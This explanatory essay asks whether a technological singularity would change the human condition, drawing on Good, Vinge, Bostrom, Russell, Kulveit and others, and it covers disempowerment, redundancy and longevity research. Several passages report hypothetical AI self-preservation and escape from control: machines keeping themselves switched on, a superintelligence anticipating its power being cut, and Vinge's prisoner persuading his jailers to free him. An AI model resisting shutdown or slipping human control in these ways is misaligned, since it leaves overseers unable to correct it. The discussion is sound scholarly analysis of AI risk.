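# Would the technological singularity fundamentally change the human condition?

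## What "singularity" and "human condition" mean

The technological singularity is the hypothetical creation of machines or minds more intelligent than humans, after which progress would no longer be mainly the work of humans. Mathematicians and computer scientists developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s. It spread through science fiction and futurism, and philosophers and economists now write about it too. Writers disagree about whether and when such minds might appear, and about how they would affect people. Some expect a change in human life as large as the first appearance of humans. Others expect new machines and new problems but little change in people themselves, and a few think the largest change came long ago, with industry or earlier.

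Part of the disagreement is about words. "Singularity" has meant many things, and "human condition" is vaguer still.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops behaving regularly, as the function 1/x does at zero, where it has no value. The first known use of the word for human history goes back to John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design early electronic computers. The evidence is one sentence in a memorial essay, *John von Neumann* (1958), by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. He did not record which of them chose the word. Just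 before this, he quotes von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose their curiosity about science, and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind". The passage does not mention thinking machines.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, made the link to machine intelligence in a 1965 paper. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Later writers often omit the condition that ends Good's sentence, that the machine be docile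 enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

The argument establishes a feedback loop. It does not establish that the loop speeds up, because inventors tend to make the easy improvements first and each later one may be harder to find. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, draws the consequence: an explosion follows only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. A growth law that Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses makes the condition exact. Let X be the stock of knowledge, and let it grow at the rate

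dX/dt = gX^φ

where g is a constant and the exponent φ expresses how strongly existing knowledge helps people (or machines) to find more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential and X doubles at fixed intervals. If φ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If φ is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and X reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose that φ is 2, that X starts at 1 and that g is one hundredth per year. X then doubles after 50 years, again after another 25, again after another 12 and a half, and in year 100 the equation gives no answer at all.

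That is a singularity in the mathematician's sense, and hardly anyone expects the real world to follow the curve to infinity. Sandberg treats an infinity in such a model as a sign that some other process must take over before that date. He also regrets the name, since it has led people to dismiss the whole subject on the grounds that nothing physical becomes infinite.

The current sense of "singularity" comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, who presented it at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes, one of which was artificial intelligence. Alternatively, large computer networks might "wake up" together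 with their users, people might become so closely connected to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge knew Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. For Vinge, the superhuman mind was the essence of the singularity, and without it the world would merely get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also differed from Good, who had mentioned control only in a subordinate clause. Vinge made it the main worry, writing that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be a tool of humankind than humans are the tools of rabbits.

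### The discussion of 1998

Five years later, the economist Robin Hanson tried to clarify the idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) complained that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that nobody stayed on one point long enough to examine it. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, including Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and thirteen did. Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list, an email forum for people optimistic about technology.

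Early in the exchange Vinge boiled his idea down to two claims, which Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, repeated for the list:

1. Superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of technical progress if that progress continues for another few years.
2. Its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Vinge left everything else open, including whether the takeoff would be hard or soft, or would come at all. He called it foolish to bet but still ranked the possibilities. He put a very hard takeoff first. Second was a future with no singularity, because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of large software. He ranked "Metaman" lower. In this gentle version, humanity and its machines come to form a single superorganism. Vinge recalled an audience member at a 1982 conference saying that this version had happened centuries ago.

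The two claims are much milder than Vinge's 1993 essay, in which he wrote of discarding all existing models of the world. In a post to the list, Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and identified the timing as the radical part of the idea. Most thoughtful people would grant that a billion years of improving technology might produce superhuman minds and a world that nobody alive can picture. Vinge expected such minds within decades and such a world a few years later. As far as Hanson could tell, the argument for this early timing was that progress speeds up when the processors that do the thinking speed up. He objected that progress had quickened enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that in the century before 1998 computing had become vastly faster with little effect on the overall rate of progress. These objections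 are evidence against a simple proportion between processor speed and progress, but they leave open what happens once computers do the research themselves, which no computer could do in 1998.

Bostrom, one of the thirteen commentators, pointed out that people were using "singularity" for three separate claims. The first, which he called "verticality", is that technological development will suddenly become extremely fast. The second is that superintelligence will emerge, meaning a mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. The third, unpredictability, is that humans cannot know what the world will be like after the singularity. Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom asked whether, if only the first two came true, there would have been no singularity or one that Vinge was wrong about. He regarded this as a purely verbal question, but one worth settling to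 avoid misunderstandings.

Some of these claims could be true without the others. Bostrom imagined a world where machines build things molecule by molecule but only humans can design what they build. Progress would be very fast by ordinary standards, but the difficulty of designing complicated products would limit it. Vinge agreed that this would not be a singularity. A superintelligence could also conceivably take a century to make much difference, perhaps because it lacked factories or permission. Bostrom doubted the claim of unpredictability even if the other two were true, and the dispute continues.

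By 2009 Sandberg had listed nine meanings of "technological singularity", and he credited Bostrom with first noticing the three main groups among them. A few of the nine conflict. For example, the singularity can mean ever-accelerating change or the moment when acceleration ends and growth begins to level off. A third meaning is a shift to a new form of organisation, for instance when artificial minds succeed humanity, and it does not require any particular rate of growth.

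For a question about human life, the best of Bostrom's three claims to base a definition on is superintelligence, along with its consequence that humans no longer produce most progress. Including suddenness in the definition would rule out a slow transition from the start. Including unpredictability would be worse, because it would make the question unanswerable before anyone had looked at the evidence.

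### The human condition

The human condition consists of the features of life that all or nearly all humans share. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt gave the phrase its best-known treatment in *The Human Condition* (1958), published the same year as Ulam's essay. The conditions she listed are life itself, natality and mortality, worldliness, plurality, and the earth. By natality she meant that people are born and that each newcomer can begin something unexpected. By worldliness she meant that humans live among lasting things they have made, such as houses, tools and works of art. By plurality she meant that many people share the earth, all human and no two the same.

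Arendt distinguished the human condition from human nature, which she doubted anyone could define. She held that whatever people make becomes a condition of their lives, so the human condition can change while people remain human. The most radical change she could imagine was emigration to another planet, where people would live entirely under conditions they had made themselves, but she thought even those emigrants would still be human.

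Bostrom's approach is that of a forecaster. He counts as technology any useful information that people pass on by culture, language and double-entry bookkeeping included, and he holds technological change largely responsible for long-run trends in what he calls the "basic parameters of the human condition". These are the size of the world population, life expectancy, education, material living standards, the nature of work, communication, health care, war, and the effects of human activity on the natural environment. Since people can measure most of these, they can also ask how far a parameter would have to move before the human condition was over. Bostrom answers with a list. A "posthuman condition" has at least one of these features:

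- a population of more than one trillion persons;
- a life expectancy of more than 500 years;
- mental capacities, in a large fraction of the population, more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum;
- near-complete control by most people, most of the time, over what their senses take in;
- psychological suffering so reduced that it is rare;
- any other change as large or as profound as one of these.

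Bostrom's definition of "posthuman" doesn't require any change to human biology, since a population of a trillion ordinary people would meet it. Bostrom concedes that the definition is vague and arbitrary, and it gives some odd results because it leaves out wealth and government. By his extrapolation, if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half-century, the world would be almost fifty times richer in 2100 than in 2007, yet its inhabitants might still cross none of the five specific thresholds. If machines made every important decision while people went on living for about eighty years with the usual griefs, that world would also cross none of the five, and it could count as posthuman only under the final catch-all criterion. Yet loss of control is a large part of what Vinge meant when he wrote that the human era would end.

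The two lists supply most of what a fuller account needs, and Vinge's worry supplies the rest. The human condition then has three parts.

**Circumstances** are the measurable conditions of life, such as health, wealth, work and population size. Nearly all of Bostrom's parameters are circumstances, as is his population of a trillion people.

**Standing** concerns whether humans direct their own affairs and whether other people and their institutions need them. Arendt's plurality is relevant here because she saw it as the basis of politics, where people speak and act among their equals. A being that related to humans as humans relate to rabbits would not be their equal.

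**Basic limits** are death, a single body, a separate mind and dependence on other people. Arendt's natality and mortality mostly belong here, along with Bostrom's thresholds for mental capacity and for control of the senses.

The distinction between improving people's circumstances and changing their limits is not perfectly sharp. When life expectancy rises from forty to eighty because fewer children die, circumstances have improved but the limit has hardly moved, since the very old still die at about the same ages as before. A life expectancy of 500 years would require people to stop ageing as they now do. Ending psychological suffering might count as either kind of change, depending on whether people removed its causes or rebuilt the brain that feels it.

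A cure for ageing shows why the division matters. Bostrom notes that if people's yearly risk of dying stayed permanently at its level at age 20, they could expect to live for roughly a thousand years. Life expectancy at a constant risk is one divided by the yearly chance of dying, so a chance of one in a thousand gives a thousand years. About half of all people would still be alive just before turning 700. Everyone would still die eventually, from accidents, murder or infections, but nobody would die of old age, and one of the oldest limits on human life would have shifted radically.

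Suppose this happens in a world that humans still govern. Voters choose parliaments, firms need workers, children need parents, and human doctors administer the cure. Circumstances would change in many ways, with careers and marriages lasting for centuries, but standing might not change at all. In the opposite case, people age and die as they do now, but machines run the economy and the state so well that nobody has any use for human judgement. Standing has collapsed, while the basic limits are unchanged. Someone who asks only whether "the human condition" has changed will answer yes in both cases and miss how little they have in common.

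### Speed and depth

The speed of a change is separate from its depth. Bostrom describes two paths out of the human condition, one gradual and one abrupt, that both end at the same posthuman level. He uses the name "singularity hypothesis" only for the abrupt path. Its supporters usually add that the change will come within a few decades, but he points out that this is a further claim, since a sudden change could be a thousand years away. Supporters also differ on the pace they expect. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who put the singularity at around 2045, described a steadily accelerating advance across many technologies, whereas Vinge had suggested that the old rules might stop applying "in the blink of an eye".

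Superintelligence does not strictly require acceleration. Sandberg gives a model in which human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence rises linearly, Y = a + bt, from a starting level a far below X. Machines match humans at time t = (X − a)/b and surpass them afterward, although their rate of improvement never increases. People might still be shocked, because they are poor at distinguishing between levels of intelligence below the human level. Machines could therefore seem to make no progress for decades and then suddenly overtake humans.

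The same holds for a phase change, which is a shift to a different kind of life or growth rather than more of the same. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and few historians would call its effects shallow for that reason. A transition too slow for any one generation to notice might transform all three parts of the human condition. Speed can affect where people end up, since they have less time to steer a sudden change, but it doesn't determine how deep the change is. A year of rapid invention might leave all three parts much as they were.

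As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They also do a growing share of the laboratories' research, though they do not yet do it reliably without people.

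## The case that losing first place in intelligence would change human life

People who expect the singularity to transform human life often begin with rank. No other animal comes close to humans in intelligence, and a great deal seems to follow from that, including who decides which forests remain standing and which species live in them. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans shape the conditions of their own lives because they out-think every other creature.
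2. Machines will out-think humans.
3. The power to shape human conditions will therefore pass to machines, or humans will keep it only through the machines' goodwill.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, starts from nearly the same premises but draws a more cautious conclusion. He writes that people will face the problem of retaining power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves, where power means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. As a solution, he proposes machines that are uncertain what people want and therefore defer to them. Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, took a bleaker view in a 1951 lecture in Manchester. He thought that machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control".

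The conclusion is about humanity's standing: people could lose their say in how the world is run even if their circumstances improved enormously. Russell calculates that giving everyone on Earth a respectable living standard by rich-country norms would mean raising world output about tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, and he thinks general-purpose AI could do this with technologies that already exist.

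*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends the second premise with the record of automation. Once computers can do a task, they generally come to do it far better and faster than people, and in some cases they surpassed human professionals almost as soon as they matched them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, adds reasons based on hardware. Engineers can speed up a digital mind, pause it, or copy it together with everything it has learned, and many copies can pool their experience. Nobody can do these things with a brain, and the advantages grow as computers improve. Genewein and colleagues therefore think machine intelligence is unlikely to level off near the human level, at least for groups of machines working together.

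### Humans and gorillas

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge compared the singularity to the rise of human life on Earth because both speed up problem solving. Other animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, in which the unsuccessful die and the rest breed. Humans can test a plan in their heads and reject a bad one before acting on it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such tests at much higher speeds would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

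Russell's comparison, which he calls "the gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), is about subordination. In Edoardo Campanella's (2024) account, around ten million years ago the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise, by chance, to the lineage that led to humans. That lineage developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world, and gorillas have had little say in anything since. Russell told the journalist Danny Fortson that "their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow."

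A gorilla's body, lifespan and family life are probably much as they would be if humans had never existed. But whether any gorillas will be alive in a hundred years now depends on park budgets, poachers, tourists and plans for roads, which no gorilla can influence or understand. Some gorillas are well looked after, and a few get treatment from vets when they fall ill. So a species can lose its standing while its basic limits stay the same, and kind treatment doesn't restore that standing.

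The comparison is incomplete. An article in The Next Web describes Russell's question as whether humans can maintain "their supremacy and autonomy" among much more intelligent machines, but people can have autonomy without supremacy. Danes, for example, run most of their own affairs although Denmark has no supremacy over other countries. Losing first place would end human autonomy only if the gap in intelligence were very wide or the machines' aims conflicted with people's.

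Gorillas also had no part in designing humans, whereas people will decide, at least at first, what the machines are for. When Fortson asked whether vastly superior machines would go on working for people, Russell rejected the assumption that they would treat humans as humans have treated other species. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) describes a philosophical tradition going back to Kant that even gives a reason to expect goodwill, since it holds that more rational beings understand better what is moral and are better able to act on it. Those who fear superintelligence generally reply with what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, goodwill won't come with intelligence, and people will have to design machines to have it.

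In Vinge's picture of success, a person would own a willing servant with a thousand times their abilities, able to grant every safe wish and still have almost all its time free. People would then live in a universe they never really understood, "filled with benevolent gods". They might be very happy, but they would depend on the machines' goodwill, which is the second half of the conclusion.

### Why holders reject the comparison with tools

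Machines have outdone people at particular tasks for centuries, and people have stayed in charge. Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, reports hearing the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and never took over the world. He thinks it is hardly worth refuting. The reasons for rejecting it still matter, because they show what would have to be new about intelligent machines.

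A calculator performs only the calculations its user enters, but an AI agent that receives a goal must choose intermediate goals, which its user may not have thought of. Russell argues that almost any objective produces the subgoal of staying switched on, even if nobody builds in a survival instinct, because a machine that is off achieves nothing. On this account, people still set the final goal but can lose control over the steps the machine chooses to reach it.

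Earlier tools also did not improve themselves. Smiths made better ploughs, so progress in ploughs made good smiths more valuable. If machines design better machines, as Good imagined, progress would no longer make humans more valuable in this way.

A third difference is generality. The power loom automated weaving and little else, so weavers' children could find other work. Russell's general-purpose AI would design bridges, improve crop yields, run elections and teach children to read. Workers who lost one job to it could not count on finding another that it could not do.

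Today's AI systems only partly fit this description, since people still choose most of the systems' projects and check much of their work. Proponents of this view are making a claim about what happens when people stop doing so.

### When institutions no longer need people

Vinge's essay repeats a remark by the engineer Eric Drexler that, with sufficiently powerful technology, governments might decide they no longer need citizens. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar idea into a full argument that people could permanently lose influence over their civilisation without any dramatic seizure of power.

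The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well. This is partly because people control them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a firm needs staff. A government that lets its people starve soon has little revenue and no army, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to keep them fed, schooled and fairly content.

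Suppose machines become cheaper and better than people in one role after another. A firm that keeps its human staff loses customers to a firm that doesn't, and a ministry that relies on human analysts gets slower advice than its rivals abroad. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, but together they end the dependence of firms and states on people. The state collects its revenue from automated firms, machines guard the borders, and a general strike would stop nothing. People's deliberate control also weakens, because those without wages have little to spend and a government that can do without their cooperation has less to fear from ignoring an election.

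The same reasoning applies to culture, though less obviously. Until recently every song, slogan and custom had to pass through human minds to spread, and a custom that ruined the people who practised it tended to disappear with them. Machines that write, perform and keep people company weaken that check.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that if people lose influence over the economy, politics or culture, they will lose influence over the other two as well. Economic power influences politics and what people read and watch, and changes in culture alter how people vote and spend. People who wanted to reverse the process would need the economic and political influence they had lost, so Kulveit and colleagues call it effectively irreversible.

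80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by a nonprofit that gives career advice, notes that such disempowerment could happen even if developers prevented AI systems from seeking power. It could happen even if every machine obeyed its owner. Russell's deferential machines would not be enough to prevent it, because a machine that defers to a firm's managers will help them dismiss the workforce.

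Power might pass to the people who own the machines rather than to the machines themselves, but this might make little difference to everyone else. The owners might not keep that power for long, because an owner who insists on approving every decision falls behind competitors who let the machines decide. Vinge made a similar point about governments in 1993. He thought each advance in automation gave such a compelling competitive advantage that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

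The case rests mainly on the claim about dependence, for which the historical evidence is mixed. Political scientists have long argued that governments funded by oil tend to answer less to their citizens than those funded by taxes. Norway, though, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Rich countries also spend heavily on people whose labour nobody needs, such as the very old. But Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and govern, and pensioners can vote and have children who work. No society has yet been able to do without the labour of almost everyone at once. Kulveit and colleagues have identified a protection that people would lose, but nobody knows how well laws, habits and affection would protect them without it.

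### When effort loses its practical point

People could keep all their political rights even if nobody had any use for their work. Russell told Fortson that most people would probably have "no economic function" if the status quo continued. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he also warned a US Senate subcommittee that society might gradually become enfeebled as the incentive to learn declined.

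Even if machines did every task better than people, some paid work would remain for people as long as machine time was scarce. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because each hour she spends typing is an hour she can't bill for legal work. The effect on paid work would therefore depend on how cheap machine time became.

Genewein and colleagues offer an estimate. They expect hardware to give about 1.5 times more computing per dollar each year and better algorithms to cut the computing a task needs to about a third. Combining and rounding these figures, they conclude that the cost of a fixed AI workload could fall at least fourfold a year. After t years, a workload that costs a billion dollars today would then cost

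1,000,000,000 / 4^t dollars.

That comes to about $250,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and just under $1,000 after ten. An employer has little reason to pay a person much more than the machine costs for the same result, so pay for such work would fall toward the machine's price, even if that were too little to live on.

They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization". Mental work that AI can already do would become a cheap standard commodity, much as cloth did once machines made it, even if the most advanced systems stopped improving. They acknowledge two weak points in the estimate. More advanced systems may need far more computing, and the jobs that still required humans would become bottlenecks, which would keep the people who do them valuable until someone automated those jobs too.

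In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do with themselves if the singularity went well. He assumes for the sake of argument that the machines are safe, that there is plenty for everyone and that people govern themselves sensibly. He distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. The first, shallow redundancy, is the loss of paid work. Many people already live without jobs, including the retired and the idle rich, and many of them happily fill their days with gardening, exercise, study and grandchildren.

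Deep redundancy begins when those activities lose their practical point too. Someone who runs to stay healthy could get the same benefit from a drug. Someone who furnishes a flat to her own taste could leave it to a machine that predicts her taste better than she does. A student of Italian might have the language put directly into his brain, and a robot might look after small children with more skill and patience than their parents. People could still do all these things, but the results would no longer require their effort.

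Bostrom does not conclude that such lives would be bad. They could be full of pleasure and beauty, and people could adopt artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Some purposes would also survive because they require a particular person. A woman in hospital may want her brother to visit as he promised, and a robot could not keep that promise for him. Much of what people need from one another is of this kind, which limits the argument considerably. But even these purposes could be lost to machines if, for example, the patient came to prefer the robot's company.

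In their essay *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen and Avital Balwit, who works at the AI company Anthropic, write as enthusiasts who expect AI to help people flourish as never before. They nevertheless predict a crisis over what it means to be human, which could come much sooner. Humans have always been the most intelligent beings they know of, and the next generations will have to find meaning in their lives without that position.

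This change would be psychological, and it could happen before machines had power over anyone and while most people still had jobs. It is also the easiest of these changes to imagine people getting used to. Most people are already used to knowing someone cleverer than they are, and it's doubtful that many base their self-respect on the intelligence of the species. Scholars, programmers and others who have built their lives on being clever may find it harder to adjust.

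Genewein and colleagues consider defining superintelligence as the point where adding a large group of humans to the system would make virtually no difference to its performance. They choose another definition, partly because this one could wrongly suggest that humans would be obsolete. They write that even if people had nothing to add to the machine's thinking, it would still take people to use it for things that people find worthwhile. That leaves humans the role of customers, who don't have to know how the work is done but are needed only as long as they can pay.

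### From intelligence to power

The weakest step in the argument from rank is from greater intelligence to greater power. Some critics think the idea of "greater intelligence" is itself confused. Müller observes that Bostrom and Kurzweil seem to assume that intelligence has a single dimension, so that one could rank all minds from least to most intelligent, and that neither discusses intelligence at any length. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions.

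Russell agrees with Kelly that intelligence has many dimensions. A chess program plans very well but remembers nothing, while a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, and he expects no single moment at which AI exceeds human intelligence. He argues that this should not reassure us. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only where humans let them. This is a good reply, because the argument from rank doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. Machines would only have to be better than humans at the things that decide who gets their way, such as planning, persuasion and invention.

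However, power does not follow intelligence very closely among people. Physicists seldom run countries, and the physicist Michael Nielsen has questioned whether intelligence brings dominance. Defenders of the argument can answer that differences between people are tiny compared with the gap between people and gorillas. But human history raises a further doubt about the first premise. For most of the past two or three hundred thousand years, people with brains much like ours lived in small bands of hunter-gatherers. They came to dominate the planet only after their numbers and shared knowledge had grown, so individual intelligence, though necessary, was plainly not enough.

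People who hold this view can concede all of that and reply that machines would have the other advantages too. Copies of a machine would start with everything the original had learned, whereas each human child must be taught from the beginning. Genewein and colleagues also define superintelligence by comparison with groups. Such a system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time. It would therefore be a match for organised humanity, unlike a lone genius.

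Even so, a machine cannot act on the world by thinking alone. Turing considered turning off the power at strategic moments, but put little faith in it. Russell replies that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that and taken precautions. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about 32 seconds of the jailers' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually find some "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Both replies assume that something the machine could say or do would work, but the prisoner's speed would be useless against jailers who never listened. Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, since physics and the difficulty of some computations would limit it too.

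A more convincing reply is that nobody would spend billions on such a machine and then ignore it. It would repay the investment by running laboratories, managing money and giving advice that people follow. Companies and governments would give it access for ordinary commercial and military reasons, and those that held back would risk falling behind. The argument that intelligence leads to power then needs an extra premise, that people will keep handing authority to machines as long as they benefit, which is a decision gorillas never faced. The premise is plausible, but it is a prediction about politics and business, and people could make it false by acting differently.

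### Without a sudden jump

If people hand over power a little at a time, losing first place in intelligence would change human life even without an intelligence explosion. The human lineage took millions of years to overtake the gorilla lineage. Russell told Fortson to expect a steady series of advances rather than a "big bang", and Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only slow, ordinary competition.

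Genewein and colleagues doubt that human-level AI would transform society in a single step. They think that if AI progress continues to accelerate, a series of transformations is more likely, as AI brings breakthroughs in one field of science and technology after another. They also say AI may matter no more than the internet or the smartphone, and may spread slowly enough for societies to adapt. They consider how thriving humans would fit in among advanced machines a more important and more difficult question than how those machines would organise themselves, but they leave it outside the scope of their work. Their report is much better evidence for the second premise than for any conclusion about human life.

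A slow change gives people more time to object, but there may never be a clear moment to do so. It also leaves more time for the change to be interrupted. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. But mass unemployment might bring in a government that banned further automation, or a collapse in consumer spending might bankrupt the firms that build the machines. The timing would matter a great deal, because voters can stop automation only while governments still have to listen to them.

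## The case that the change would reach death, the body and the mind

The argument from rank assumes that people stay as they are while machines improve, an assumption many enthusiasts for the singularity reject. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from a longer 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers writes that people who want to match machines in speed and capacity will probably have to give up their biological brains. On this view, who is in charge after the singularity matters less than whether people still age, have only one body and think alone.

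The argument is that ageing, low spirits and forgetfulness are physical processes, so people can in principle learn to control them, and will if research continues for long enough. Superintelligent machines would do the research much faster, so people alive today might live to use the results.

### The technological completion conjecture

Under Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, the general form of this idea, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, as long as research and development never effectively stop. He argues that even if nobody funds a technology directly, general progress in instruments and understanding will at some point make it easy enough to develop with little effort.

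Bostrom admits that the conjecture could be false. A technology might be consistent with the laws of physics and still be too hard to develop, however much effort people put in, or people might be able to develop it and never do so. But he asks people who doubt that anyone will control ageing whether they think it is impossible or merely far off, and whether they expect failure even after 200 or 10,000 years of research. He also points out that an obstacle would have to block every route out of the human condition. If software became too complex to manage, biotechnology might still succeed. A ban would have to hold in every country, more or less forever.

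This conjecture is persuasive about the very long run, but it doesn't show that any particular technology is possible. There is some independent evidence that ageing can be slowed, because bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, so a mammal's body need not wear out within 120. There is no comparable evidence that a mind can be moved out of its brain. The conjecture also gives no dates. Superintelligence matters to the argument because it might do in a decade what would take human researchers a thousand years.

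Kurzweil reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a sudden intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued from a "law of accelerating returns", under which performance in computing, communications and biotechnology doubles about every two years. Bostrom objects that Kurzweil chose fast-growing fields. The world economy, which reflects all useful inventions, weighted by economic importance, has doubled only about every 20 years.

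In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil predicted that medicine would reach "longevity escape velocity" in the early 2030s. From then on, each year of research would add at least a year to the life people have left. A woman of 60 who could expect another 25 years would still expect at least 25 more at 70. A series of improvements that each came in time for her would be enough, without a complete cure for ageing.

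### Which limits would move

Control of ageing would delay death. Bostrom also expects people to control the brain circuits behind well-being, and perhaps their own personalities and romantic attachments. Such control would make people less dependent on each other, because they could set their own level of contentment without needing as much from friends, and could switch off an attachment to avoid heartbreak.

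Better memory and reasoning would enlarge a mind but leave it separate from others. To end that separation, people would have to share thoughts far more directly than speech allows. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) imagines someone who has just turned 170 and talks to friends in a language descended from English that can express thoughts no present-day human could have. In *Transhumanist Values* (2005), he compares people trying to picture such a life to chimpanzees, which cannot understand human ambitions or philosophy.

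A mind copied into a computer would no longer be limited to one body. A person who existed as software could live in a robot or a virtual world, think thousands of times faster than a brain, and run in many places at once. Backup copies would also protect against accidents, if a restored copy is the same person.

### Longevity medicine in late 2026

By late 2026 AI had helped produce promising drug candidates, but nobody had shown that any of them lengthened a human life. One of the best known was rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine designed with AI to treat a disease that scars the lungs. *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows* (Öz, 2026) describes a new analysis of blood from 42 patients in an earlier trial. Researchers measured nearly 3,000 proteins and ran the results through six "ageing clocks", computer models that estimate biological age. All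 six gave lower ages for patients on the drug, while the placebo group changed little. At one dose, the clocks that estimate age in years showed a fall of about 2.7 to 3.5 years after four weeks.

The improvement then levelled off, and the study lasted only 12 weeks. Every patient had a serious lung disease, so their blood may have looked younger only because their lungs were recovering. Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, has commercial reasons for optimism, but in a 2026 interview with Fabiana Negrin Ochoa of *The Wall Street Journal* he called the idea that AI had brought us close to doubling lifespans "absolute nonsense". He said that in 150 years nobody had clinically proved that a drug extends life, presumably meaning by slowing ageing, since antibiotics and insulin save lives. Even if regulators approve rentosertib for lung disease, he thinks proving that it works against ageing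 will take a decade.

A more radical approach, cellular reprogramming, aims to return old cells to a younger state. According to Nature's *World first therapy to make cells young again given to a person* (2026), the first participant in a clinical trial had received such a treatment by June. The Harvard geneticist David Sinclair, who co-founded a company that develops these therapies, said in December that the first human trials had improved patients' vision. Anadolu Ajansı's *Yapay zeka yaşlanma karşıtı ilacın geliştirilmesini hızlandırdı* also reports his claim that AI had cut more than a century of laboratory work on an anti-ageing pill to weeks. But improved vision doesn't show that the therapy would extend life, and treating the eye would not make the rest of the body younger.

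If Sinclair is even roughly right, AI is speeding up discovery much more than testing. To learn whether a drug lengthens life, researchers have to wait for people to die, and more capable AI doesn't shorten that wait. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in a June 2026 essay that biomedical testing might not keep pace with the flow of new drug candidates, according to The Rundown AI's *Insilico’s AI-designed drug shows an early aging signal in lung disease patients*.

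Early signs of slower ageing could shorten the wait to find out whether a drug extends life. Afshar (2026), in *Scientists find ways to extend mice's lives*, describes an experiment on male mice that received one of four life-extending drugs or a restricted diet. Eight months later, a machine-learning program could distinguish their body chemistry from that of untreated mice, before any difference in survival appeared. Nobody knows yet whether this works in people. A superintelligence might predict a drug's effects from a detailed model of the body, but doctors would still need a reason to trust the model, and the best one would be a record of correct predictions about real patients.

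### Whether a copied mind is the same person

In Bostrom's account of "uploading", or copying a mind onto a computer, technicians slice a preserved brain and scan the slices under powerful microscopes. Software reconstructs the network of neurons from the images and adds models of how each type of neuron behaves. A computer then runs the network. If the procedure works, the copy has the person's memories and personality.

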